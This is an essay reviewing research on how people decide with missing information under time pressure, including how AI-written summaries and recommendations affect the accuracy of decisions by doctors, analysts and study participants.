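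People's assumptions about missing information can be optimistic or pessimistic. Lipshitz and Strauss describe earlier research on fighter pilots, who assumed the worst when their sensors confirmed a threat but couldn't identify it. The pilots reasoned that an unfamiliar threat was probably a new system, and so more dangerous than the ones they knew. When the sensors couldn't confirm a threat, pilots tended to assume there was none until they learned more, because evading it would expose them to other, known threats.

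Nobody can check everything before acting, so people have to work this way much of the time. It is fairly safe as long as a wrong assumption meets a contradiction before it does harm, and a short deadline makes that less likely. Suppose contradicting evidence turns up at random, after *m* minutes on average. The chance that it arrives within *T* minutes is

1 − *e*^(−*T*/*m*).

If *m* is five minutes, a doctor with ten minutes has an 86% chance of finding out that she is wrong, and a doctor with one minute has an 18% chance. She can improve these odds by looking for the evidence, but people under stress tend to stop looking early. She also can't undo some actions, such as giving an injection, though she can stop others halfway, such as a transfusion.

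The officers' accounts are from memory, and some of the groups are small. The accounts also cover only doubts the officers had noticed, because the researchers asked for those. Lipshitz and Strauss define uncertainty as a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action. A doctor who doesn't notice a gap in her information feels no such doubt, so she has no reason to ask the mother or prepare for a reaction. She makes the same assumption as a doctor who thought about the gap, but she isn't ready to drop it.

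### Confident with half the evidence

Even people who know that evidence is missing can adjust too little for it. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students short accounts of six legal disputes. Some students read both sides' arguments in every case. The others read only the plaintiff's, only the defendant's or neither, depending on the case. Everyone then predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would vote for the plaintiff.

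The researchers made it easy to allow for the missing side. They reminded students at every case that the jurors had seen more, and the arguments contained no facts beyond the background that everyone read. Students still leaned towards the side they had seen, and a second group of 203 leaned further when actors delivered longer arguments on video. These are the average predictions of votes for the plaintiff:

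| Arguments | Plaintiff's side only | Both sides | Defendant's side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| On video | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

Seeing one side also made people slightly more confident. Students gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number. With written arguments, the range averaged 10.4 votes wide for students who had seen one side and 11.1 for those who had seen both, although the one-sided predictions were no more accurate. Students seem to have felt more certain when they read a consistent story than when they read a dispute.

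In another experiment, asking people about the side they hadn't seen removed more than half of the bias. Each of 149 students read one side of two cases, and half of them had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger before predicting the votes. The average gap between predictions from the plaintiff's side and the defendant's side was 7.1 votes without that question and 2.7 with it. Students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so the bias apparently came from not thinking about that side rather than from a low opinion of it.

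The usual disclaimer, "This summary may be incomplete," may not work, because it resembles the reminders in the first experiment, which didn't prevent the bias. "Signs against bleeding: not assessed" is closer to the question that worked, because it directs the doctor to something specific. However, these experiments didn't test either line.

Readers who get no hint that information is missing may feel they have enough. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people in the United States to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and a neutral fact. The other groups each read the neutral fact and only one set of arguments.

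People who saw about half the information rated it just as adequate as people who saw all of it, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. But their recommendations depended heavily on which half they had read. About 88% of those who read only the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who read everything and 23% of those who read only the case for staying separate.

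Some of the people who had read only one side then received the other, and about two-thirds of them kept their original recommendation. Gehlbach and colleagues report that the two groups' combined recommendations were then much like those of people who had read everything from the start. But pooling two groups that began on opposite sides will produce something near an even split anyway, so this similarity is less reassuring than it sounds.

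Neither paper reports a time limit. Both also used arguments about other people's disputes, while a trauma doctor is more likely to be missing a fact than an argument. Hurried people would presumably make even less allowance for information they haven't seen, since thinking about it takes time, but these experiments can't confirm that.

People sometimes assume that missing information is unfavorable. Brenner and colleagues mention several studies in which people rated options described by a list of features and seemed to assume that a missing feature was worse than average. An ambulance crew that sees a blank next to "surgeons ready" for one of three hospitals might therefore avoid that hospital. If the crew instead read a paragraph that never mentioned surgeons, there would be no blank to show that the information was missing.

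### A summary with no allergy line

Suppose the doctor wants to give the injured child an antibiotic related to penicillin for an open fracture. The aid's summary reads: hit by a car, open fracture of the left shin, pulse 125, blood pressure 95 over 60, no long-term illnesses. It contains nothing about allergies, which could mean three things.

| Meaning | How it came about | Words that would make it clear | What the doctor should do |
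|---|---|---|---|
| No allergy | Someone asked the mother and wrote down "none known", and the aid left this out as unremarkable | "Allergies: none known" | Give the drug |
| Not recorded | Nobody asked, so the field is blank | "Allergies: not recorded" | Ask the mother |
| Not checked | The aid used only the ambulance report and never opened the hospital record | "Allergies: not checked" | Open the record, or ask the mother |

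The doctor is tempted to assume that the child has no allergy, because that lets the doctor carry on and because "no long-term illnesses" suggests that someone went through the child's history. Any of the three labels would remove the ambiguity in three words, which take less than a second to read.

In an invented example, 1,000 children have summaries with no allergy line. For 700 of them, a parent has said that there are no known allergies, but two of these children will react to the drug anyway. For the other 300, nobody asked or the aid didn't check, and 15 are allergic. If the summaries are unlabeled, a doctor can't tell the two groups apart and has to treat every child as having a 1.7% risk. To find the 15, she would have to question all 1,000 families. With labels, she can find them by questioning only the 300, provided the parents know about the allergy.

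Worse, the record may list an allergy that the aid left out, as AI summaries sometimes omit important facts. A program that copies the allergy field into a fixed line on the screen guards against this better than telling a language model to mention anything important.

A hospital could also do without the labels by adopting a rule that a missing allergy line always means no known allergy. Doctors would have to know the rule, and the aid could never leave the line out for another reason, such as being unable to open the record. A language model that writes each summary from scratch is poorly suited to this.

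### USS Vincennes and the Navy's display

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. They shot it down only seven minutes after it took off, which left little time to correct the mistake.

The airliner had not answered the ship's radio warnings. Like a missing allergy line, its silence had several possible explanations. An attacker might ignore a warning, but an airline crew might not hear it or realize it was meant for them.

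Telling crews to assume the best would not have solved the problem. A year earlier, the captain of another American ship, USS Stark, had held his fire because he believed an approaching Iraqi jet was no threat, and the jet hit his ship with two missiles.

After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced teams in the program's early simulations sometimes kept their first assessment of an aircraft throughout, regardless of new information. They also misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

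The program built a prototype display with a panel called "Basis for Assessment", which gave the system's judgment of whether an aircraft was a threat. Below the judgment, the panel listed the evidence for and against it and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to believe it. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming that it carries a weapon. An officer who saw this assumption listed could send a friendly aircraft to check.

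In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison expected the panel to make officers aware of missing data, which they thought could matter as much as the data they had. They cite research that found Army intelligence analysts were less inclined to favor evidence for what they already believed when a display marked the uncertainty in enemy units' positions.

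The researchers tested the prototype by having eight expert teams play two scenarios with their usual equipment and two with the prototype added. The scenarios packed a very large number of contacts, many of them ambiguous, into a short time. With the prototype, teams identified more of the critical contacts in the early and middle parts of a scenario, and more often took defensive action in time against imminent threats. They didn't issue more warnings. They also needed to ask each other for basic data less.

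These results support the display as a whole, but they don't show that listing assumptions helped, because the researchers lacked the resources to measure each panel's effect. The prototype also drew each aircraft's height and distance over time and reminded officers which actions were due, and either feature could explain the gains. Observers noted that officers mostly used the top half of the display, which the designers had reserved for quick decisions. The list of evidence and assumptions was in the bottom half. Officers said the list helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time, conditions quite different from the trauma doctor's.

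Another panel marked gaps much more briefly. It compared eight features of an aircraft, such as its radar signals, with those of a typical threat, and used colored squares to show whether each one matched, didn't match or was unknown. The officers didn't much like this panel or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version. The unknowns may have had nothing to do with that, but officers still had to look at the panel to learn what was missing, even if each mark took only a fraction of a second to read.

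### Training people to question their assumptions

A different approach is to teach people to look for gaps themselves. *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Wolf, 1996) starts from the idea that experienced people recognize familiar situations, much as Klein's fire commanders did, and adds strategies for checking what they have recognized. Freeman and Cohen's earlier paper, *Training Metacognitive Skills for Situation Assessment*, sets out the steps, based on interviews with 33 Army officers.

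The person begins with what the paper calls the Quick Test:

- Is there time before I have to commit myself?
- Would a mistake be costly?
- Is the situation unfamiliar, or is something wrong with my picture of it?

If any answer is no, the person acts. If all three are yes, they look for what is missing from the picture, what doesn't fit, and which assumptions it depends on. One way to do this is to imagine how each step of their reasoning could be wrong. Then they collect more data, search their memory or change an assumption.

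A trauma doctor might go through these questions in a moment. She has 20 seconds to spare, a severe reaction could kill the child, and she has just noticed that nobody mentioned allergies, so she asks. But if she hasn't noticed, and the summary seems complete, she answers no to the last question and gives the drug, as the method recommends. This kind of training helps people act on a suspicion that something is missing, and a label on the screen can prompt that suspicion.

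In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues tested their training on Army officers and found that it did not lower the officers' confidence in their evaluations or make them oversensitive to information. These findings address the risk that teaching people to doubt could also make them hesitate over everything.

The Navy planned to combine the two approaches. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a design for comparing eight teams that had the display and about five and a half hours of training with eight teams that had neither. The training included a course adapted partly from this work on critical thinking. A difference between the two groups would show that the combination works, but not how much questioning assumptions contributed.

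### Which gaps to mark

Marking gaps adds to the information load. If 40 of a record's 60 fields are blank, marking each one with its name and "not recorded" takes about three words, or 120 in total. A trauma doctor with 30 seconds to read the record would have almost no time left for the recorded values, such as blood pressure. She would also soon learn to skip the words "not recorded", even when they matter.

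Most of the missing information can't affect what the doctor does, so a gap needs a mark only if some plausible answer would lead her to act differently. A penicillin allergy matters when she is choosing an antibiotic, but not when she is deciding whether to give a patient blood. A medicine that prevents clotting might change her decision about giving blood, though it probably doesn't matter for the antibiotic.

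The allergy example shows how to check whether a label is worth the time it takes. Suppose a reaction does as much harm as a ten-minute delay, reading the label takes one second, and asking a parent takes five. For the 1,000 children, reading the labels takes 1,000 seconds and asking parents takes 1,500. The labels prevent 15 reactions, equivalent to 9,000 seconds of delay, which is more than three times the time they take. A label with only a one in 10,000 chance of preventing the same harm would save the equivalent of 0.06 seconds per child but take a full second to read, so the designer should leave it out.

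A display could show less important gaps less prominently. In *Design Considerations for Augmented Reality Supported Tactical Decision Making Systems*, Smarr, Davis and colleagues build on the Navy's work by designing alerts that appear in the user's field of view. Alerts in the top two of five levels of urgency appear at the bottom center and stay until the user acknowledges them. The rest go into a collapsible side panel. The researchers have yet to evaluate the design, which they intended for events rather than missing information. The same levels could still be applied to gaps, with a missing allergy field at one level and a missing vaccination date at another.

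The reply is persuasive for gaps that designers can foresee, such as allergies before an injection. It works less well when the aid has no information about which decision the doctor is considering, and it fails for gaps that nobody thought to list. A line stating the aid's sources could cover some of these. From the five words "Based on ambulance report only", the doctor can tell that every field in the hospital record is missing. Brenner's results with students suggest that she would give this line less weight than one that names the allergy, so designers with room for both should probably show both.

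## AI summaries compared with the source material

A doctor who sees the label "Based on ambulance report only" still doesn't know whether reading the other records would improve her decision. Some researchers study this question by counting the errors and omissions in summaries. Others give people either a summary or its source and compare how well they do. The two methods can give different results because some omissions matter more to the decision than others. A summary that omits only a patient's penicillin allergy can lead to a fatal decision, even though it has fewer omissions than a harmless summary that leaves out ten irrelevant details.

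### Sorting news articles in 1998

The US government ran the first large comparison, called SUMMAC, in May 1998, long before language models. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes how 51 professional information analysts judged newspaper articles of 300 to 2,700 words. They saw either the full text or a summary by one of 16 computer systems, most of which copied the passages that seemed most important.

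In one task, the analysts decided whether an article was relevant to a topic, such as break-ins to sensitive computer networks. Their accuracy score, which could be at most 1, combined the share of relevant articles they found with how often they were right when they called an article relevant. The last column is calculated from the frequencies that Mani and colleagues report.

| What the analysts read | Time per article | Accuracy score | Relevant articles found |
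|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 59 s | 0.67 | 59% |
| Summary with no length limit | 33 s | 0.64 | 56% |
| Summary limited to 10% of the article | 20 s | 0.53 | 44% |
| First 10% of the article | 23 s | 0.42 | 31% |

Summaries with no length limit, some as short as 17% of the article, nearly halved the time analysts took to judge relevance, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Analysts may still have lost a little accuracy, because the test could detect only differences of about 0.10 or more. Summaries limited to 10% of the article were clearly worse than the full text. When analysts called an article relevant, they were right about 80% of the time, whether they had read a summary or the full text. Short summaries mainly made them miss relevant articles, because the passage that showed an article's relevance had been left out.

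A second task was to sort articles into five categories or "none of the above". The 10% summaries cut the time from 43 seconds to 25. NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* (2000) reports a 14% loss of accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The longer summaries saved no time. The task was hard even with the full text, and any two analysts agreed on the category only 56% of the time. An experiment can't measure the harm from a summary very precisely when experts disagree this much about the source.

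At these rates, an analyst with more articles than time would find the most relevant articles by reading the 10% summaries, about 49 an hour compared with 38 from the longer summaries and 23 from full texts. The analyst can make up for a missed article by finding another, but a trauma doctor can't make up for a missed problem in one patient by treating the next. The analysts also worked for 16 to 20 hours each, and Mani and colleagues report no time limit for individual articles.

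### Text instead of graphs in intensive care

Two experiments in neonatal intensive care came closer to the doctor's problem, because staff had to choose what to do. In the first, Law and colleagues (2005) showed 40 doctors and nurses about 40 minutes of data from real babies, such as heart rate, oxygen and temperature. Half the cases appeared as graphs and half as short texts, which two experts wrote to describe the data without interpreting it. Staff chose more of the appropriate actions with the texts than with the graphs and took about as long, though most said they preferred the graphs.

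*When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) repeated the comparison with 35 staff in Edinburgh and added texts written by the computer program BT-45. Staff had three minutes per case to choose from 18 actions. The researchers set this limit to keep sessions short, not to create time pressure, and staff ran out of time in only 10 of 840 cases. The score was the share of appropriate actions chosen minus the share of inappropriate actions chosen, so a perfect answer scored 1.

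| Format | Average score | Time to first appropriate action |
|---|---|---|
| Text by experts | 0.39 | 77 s |
| Text by computer | 0.34 | 79 s |
| Graphs | 0.33 | 73 s |

People made significantly better decisions with the experts' texts than with the graphs or the computer's texts, and the graphs and the computer's texts did not differ significantly from each other. The time people took did not differ significantly either. So a summary can lead to better decisions than the data behind it, even when people have time to look at the data.

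One likely reason is that the experts left out false signals, such as a reading that drops to zero when a probe falls off. A summary that left out the reading from a slipped blood pressure cuff would help the trauma doctor in the same way. But a program that mistook a real fall in blood pressure for a slipped cuff would leave out the most important fact in the record.

The advantage was small, and the experiment may have favored the experts' texts. The three clinicians who wrote them also decided which actions counted as appropriate, so they may have emphasized information that supported those actions. The computer's texts were shorter, less coherent and less likely to group related measurements. A current language model would write more smoothly than BT-45, but it might not pick the same facts as an experienced nurse.

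### A chatbot early, late or never

With a chatbot, people can ask for the summary they want and still open the source. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested when this helps. Their 393 online participants played city council members in a town with contaminated water. The company responsible had offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants used seven documents to decide whether to accept and to write an essay explaining their decision. The documents included a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder.

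Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, with a countdown on the screen. In a trial without a limit, people had taken about 20 minutes on average. A chatbot built on GPT-4o, with all seven documents loaded, was available for the first third of the time, throughout, for the last third or never. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on how trustworthy a source was. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. These are the average scores:

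| Time limit | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

Hurried people seem to do better with a chatbot from the start, and unhurried people seem to do better if they begin alone. With 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access to the chatbot scored significantly higher than those with late access. They didn't score significantly higher than those with no chatbot, so the experiment doesn't establish that a chatbot helps hurried people write better essays. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly. The effect of the chatbot's timing did depend significantly on the time limit, so the change in pattern is probably real.

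The late group's poor result with 10 minutes may be due more to interruption than to the summaries. They got the chatbot with just over three minutes left, and 38% reported little or no use of it.

Extra time helped people much less if they had the chatbot from the start. Having 30 minutes instead of 10 added about three points without a chatbot and nearly four with late access, but only 1.2 with continuous access and 0.7 with early access. In the 30-minute condition, the chatbot gave people with continuous access 6.7 valid arguments on average, but their essays contained only 4.4. They also opened fewer documents while writing, an average of 2.4 compared with 3.6 for people without a chatbot. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's first answers anchored them.

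After 30 minutes, people with continuous access to a chatbot could give the main idea of about 2.0 of the seven documents from memory, significantly fewer than the 3.0 for people without a chatbot. The early group (2.2) and the late group (2.6) fell in between, and neither differed significantly from the group without a chatbot. After 10 minutes, every group remembered about two. For a trauma doctor, poor recall could matter a few minutes later, when she hands the child over to a surgeon who asks about something the summary left out.

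Everyone could open the documents at any time, and the chatbot could supply arguments as well as summarize, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reading a summary instead of the source. The essay score measures how many arguments people found and how well they documented them, not whether they made the right decision about the water.

### Help with searching and sorting

Military intelligence analysts face a similar task with more documents. For *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 soldiers from a master's course in intelligence and analyzed the results of 29. The soldiers had 50 news articles on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, about a third of which were directly useful. They had 25 minutes to answer questions about the attack, citing at least one source for each answer, and another five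 minutes to judge how likely various statements were.

Of 29 participants, 14 used an AI tool that answered questions in full sentences with references, shortened articles to between a third and a half of their length, and tagged names, places and dates. The other 15 had a keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph. The AI group scored 18.2 points on average, and the keyword group scored 11.5. The AI group's probability estimates were also closer to those of experienced analysts, but the group was no more confident in its estimates than the keyword group was.

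The tool helped most with questions that had short factual answers. It made no measurable difference on questions that called for an argument, and Nitzl and colleagues conclude that its value falls as information becomes more ambiguous. Another explanation is that people were running out of time. Two of the three question sets that showed no benefit came at the end, when scores were dropping in both groups.

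The experiment can't show how much the summaries contributed, because the AI group got all three features together. The soldiers rated the summaries 4.2 out of 5 and the AI search 3.4. In separate tests, the researchers found that the language model added too much of its own background knowledge to the summaries. Even a true addition is a problem for an analyst, because it looks like something a source reported.

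People who had half an hour with the AI tool also did worse than experienced analysts who worked through the sources unhurried. Those analysts, whose answers served as the standard, took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average and used the same basic tools as the group without AI.

The style of a summary can matter as well as its length. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, compared "gist" summaries, which give the essential difference between two options, with "verbatim" summaries, which keep the details. They ran two experiments with 54 people each. In the main experiment, people chose between two options by uncovering facts one at a time, up to 25 for each option. They typed notes as they went, and an AI assistant summarized them on request.

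People chose the better option more often with the assistant than without it, especially when important and unimportant facts came in random order. Gist summaries helped more than the other style in that condition, although the two styles did not differ overall. Trauma doctors also hear findings in no particular order, so there is some reason to start their AI summaries with "signs point to bleeding" rather than a list of readings.

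The assistant summarized only facts that people had already read and written down, so its summaries did not replace the source material. After each summary, it also asked what mattered to them or what they still needed to know, and that question may have contributed to the results. People with the assistant uncovered about nine more facts and lost three points for each, or roughly 28 points in total, when the reward for choosing correctly was 50. In an emergency, the extra searching would have taken time instead of points.

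### What summaries of patient records leave out

AI summaries of medical records can contain statements that the record doesn't support, but omissions appear to be more common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites two evaluations by other teams. In one, clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five unsupported statements in 147 summaries of patients' charts. In the other, 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

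Lin and colleagues looked for omissions more systematically. They trained a program on clinicians' past summaries to learn which sentences from a record clinicians tend to include. The program then searched new records for such sentences that an AI summary didn't cover. The team tested it on Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 hospital stays, showing two clinicians the program's ten strongest candidates for each stay. On average, 5.6 of the ten were confirmed as clinically meaningful omissions by at least one clinician.

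That is about 18 times the rate in the 147 chart summaries, which had roughly one omission for every three summaries. The two sets of summaries came from different systems and covered different material, but the method probably explains part of the gap, because people recognize an omission more easily when a program points to it than they notice one unaided.

The figure of 5.6 is a partial count, because the clinicians saw only ten candidates per stay. It may also be too high, because a candidate needed only one clinician's vote to count. The team didn't check doctors' summaries the same way, so the result doesn't show that AI leaves out more than a person would.

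*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) reports that GPT-4's summaries of simulated primary care records scored 7.00 out of 10, while clinicians' summaries scored 7.39. The clinicians included more relevant information and less padding, but they omitted important information more often. A fair test of an AI summary therefore compares it with what the doctor would otherwise have, which may be a colleague's incomplete summary or a record there is no time to finish reading.

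Current models may make fewer mistakes than the older ones in these studies. Hospitals can also check summaries automatically. Lin and colleagues' program checked each summary in 18 to 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. The check could run while an ambulance is on its way, but if the trauma doctor had to wait for it, it would take up about a third of her minute.

### From omissions to wrong decisions

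For an omission to cause a wrong decision, three things have to happen. The summary must leave the fact out, the fact must be one that would have changed the decision, and the doctor must not learn it in time from anyone else. If *o* is the chance of the first, *m* the chance of the second and *k* the chance that she learns the fact some other way, the chance of a wrong decision is

*o* × *m* × (1 − *k*).

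Suppose an injured child takes a medicine that prevents clotting. The summary leaves the medicine out 20% of the time, and in half of those cases, knowing about it would change the treatment. A parent or the ambulance crew mentions it 60% of the time, so the omission leads to the wrong treatment in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4% of cases.

The full record contains the medicine, but the doctor may not read far enough to find it. Clinicians in the study of primary care records took a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read one. At that pace, a doctor reads about 14% of the record in one minute. If the medicine is equally likely to be anywhere in the record, she misses it 86% of the time, and the same calculation gives a wrong treatment in about 17% of cases.

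All of these numbers except the reading time are invented. Doctors also don't read records from beginning to end. A doctor who thinks to check the patient's medicines can go straight to the list and find the answer in seconds. The summary helps most when the doctor doesn't know what to look for.

Researchers more often measure what doctors think of a summary than what they do with it. For example, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, studied "one-liners", the single sentences emergency doctors use to sum up a patient. Physicians compared AI-written and doctor-written one-liners from 99 visits for accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness. Ratings like these help in choosing between summaries, but a doctor can rate a summary highly because it reads well and never find out what it left out.

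Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, had eight physicians each review the same eight patients with heart failure and answer 19 questions about each patient's history. The physicians had the record for every patient, and for some patients they also had an AI summary with references to the original notes.

| | Record alone | Summary and record |
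|---|---|---|
| Average time for 19 questions | 10 min 18 s | 9 min 27 s |
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Neither difference was significant. Physicians who answered more questions from the summary alone finished sooner, but this doesn't prove the summary saved them time, because they may have relied on it most for patients whose histories were easy to summarize. Seven of the eight physicians said such summaries would save them time, though the measured times were less favorable.

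The test also suited the summaries, because the team designed them around the main facts of heart failure and then asked about heart failure. Still, it is mildly reassuring that physicians who had a summary answered about 70% of questions from it alone, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But answering a question about a patient's history correctly doesn't guarantee choosing the correct treatment, and these physicians spent about half a minute on each question.

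### When a summary is enough

The evidence for relying on summaries is strongest for sorting documents or getting a first idea of what they contain. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023), people used either summaries or source texts to classify texts, judge how similar texts were, and answer questions. Those with summaries did the first two tasks faster and at least as well. They also answered questions in about 61% less time, but got more of them wrong.

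This difference is to be expected, because any reasonable summary of an article about prisons will make its subject clear but may omit the detail a question asks about. In one SUMMAC test, evaluators checked whether summaries contained the answers to specific questions, such as the name of each overcrowded prison. The summaries that preserved the most answers were the longest, at 35% to 40% of the original length. A summary short enough for quick sorting is therefore likely to omit some names and numbers that someone will later need.

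The soldiers in Nitzl and colleagues' study did well on factual questions, but they could search for each answer and open the article it came from. A fixed summary helps only if its author, human or AI, anticipated the question.

The physicians in Verma and colleagues' study seem to have made a similar distinction. They relied on the summary alone for 83% of questions about a patient's dry weight (the weight without excess fluid), but for only 52% of questions about diuretic doses and 28% of questions about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart medicines. Dry weight is as exact a value as a dose, so physicians don't always need the source for a number. As with the allergy field, a program could copy the value onto the screen with its time and origin. If a language model has worked the number into a sentence, the doctor should check the original before acting on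 it.

Conflicting evidence is harder to summarize because the conflict is often the most useful part. For example, an ambulance crew might measure a child's blood pressure at 70, and the hospital's first reading might be 110. The child may have responded to fluids, or one of the cuffs may have slipped. A summary that gives only the latest reading leaves out the conflict, and "blood pressure variable" leaves out the details that could explain it. The doctor needs both readings with their times and sources, which a summary can give in about a dozen words.

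In Verma and colleagues' study, physicians found that 62% of the summaries highlighted ambiguous or inconsistent information well, and they rated larger shares as comprehensive, organized and clinically useful. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people who had 30 minutes and a chatbot throughout judged a source's trustworthiness correctly 34% of the time, compared with 44% for people without a chatbot. A summary can combine claims from a campaign pamphlet and a government brochure so that readers no longer notice which source each claim came from.

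Late access to a chatbot, by contrast, made people's arguments less one-sided. After 30 minutes, people without a chatbot had on average 4.4 more arguments on one side than on the other. For people with late access, the difference was 3.4, and they had just as many arguments in total. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer until the chatbot became available, and then added about two arguments for the offer. An AI answer can therefore help people who already know the source see what they overlooked.

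None of these experiments gave people conflicting evidence and about a minute to choose between a summary and its source. The best guess is that the trauma doctor should read a summary while the ambulance is on its way, when she needs a general picture and has time to open the record. Once the child arrives, she needs individual values from the source, such as the last three blood pressure readings, more than a better summary of them.

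## Whether the AI should say what to do

A recommendation such as "Give blood now" is about as short as an output can be, and it takes almost no time to use. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people with no deadline took about 41 seconds to make an estimate, whether they had a recommendation or no AI. Those who also got the evidence behind the recommendation took 57 seconds. Since the recommendation alone didn't save time, people presumably still thought the problem through themselves, which someone with a deadline may not be able to do.

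The dispute is therefore mostly about accuracy. A recommendation can correct a doctor's mistake if it is right, or cause one she wouldn't have made alone if it is wrong. Which happens more often depends partly on what she was thinking when the recommendation appeared.

### Staying close to the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, even if it is wrong. In Swaroop and colleagues' account, people start from the first answer and adjust away from it as they consider the evidence, but adjusting takes effort, so people in a hurry stop sooner.

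Suppose the doctor gives the child blood if she thinks the chance that the child needs it is above 50%. With plenty of time, she moves 75% of the way from the first estimate to the one the evidence supports, but in a hurry she moves 40% of the way.

| First estimate | What the evidence supports | With time | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's, wrongly 80% | 20% | 35%, no blood | 56%, gives blood |
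| Her own, wrongly 20% | 80%, as the AI then reports | 65%, gives blood | 44%, no blood |

The numbers are invented, but they show how one habit can cause both overreliance and underreliance. In the first case, the hurried doctor follows the AI when she should reject its advice, and in the second she makes the opposite mistake.

Two experiments fit this pattern. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, people saw an AI's prediction of a student's performance before making their own. When they had more time, they were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. In Cao, Gomez and Huang's *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people first answered questions on their own about counts or spatial relations, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. When they had more time for the final answer, they were more likely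 to follow the AI.

Cao and colleagues also varied how long people had to give their first answer. The effect of this time limit on how much people relied on the AI depended on the task. People generally stuck to their first answers.

These results suggest that when people have already answered, too little time to consider the AI's advice makes them rely on it less. *Offloading Score* (2026), however, refers to "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools, and cites seven studies. That may be true when the AI's answer comes first.

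The size of the effect matters too. Researchers often measure it with the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own first estimate towards the adviser's:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. Half the images in each round had a time limit. Reliance on the AI's advice is scored from 0 for a person who ignores it to 1 for a person who adopts it completely. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports an average of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a similar scale. If an expert's own estimate was 40% and the AI's was 60%, the final estimate would be about 50% without time pressure and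 51% with it.

That is a small shift, and a weight of about a half isn't necessarily a mistake. If the AI is as accurate as the expert and makes different errors, averaging their estimates is sensible. The experts did better with the AI overall, and its help offset some of the harm from time pressure. But they gave up correct estimates because of wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

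### Advice before or after deciding

Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders directly, using the puzzles about sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules. One alien was thirsty and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and tranquilizers were the treatment for low blood pressure combined with the other three symptoms.

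The best medicine scored 1, the second-best, which matched fewer symptoms, scored 0.5, and any other scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70. It also named the intermediate symptom behind its choice, such as low blood pressure, which made the advice fairly easy to check.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers on the screen. One timer showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time was up, but people could keep working. These are the results with the timers. The last column is the score multiplied by 60 and divided by the seconds per puzzle.

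| Help from the AI | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 41 | 0.86 |
| Advice first | 0.72 | 39 | 1.11 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.75 | 56 | 0.80 |

By this measure, showing advice first was clearly the best. Showing it after people gave a first answer was slightly worse than no AI, because they spent much longer on each puzzle.

The experiment didn't show a significant rise in overreliance under time pressure. One problem was that people who had worked with the timers kept the same pace after the timers disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked for a single 20-minute block, either with or without timers.

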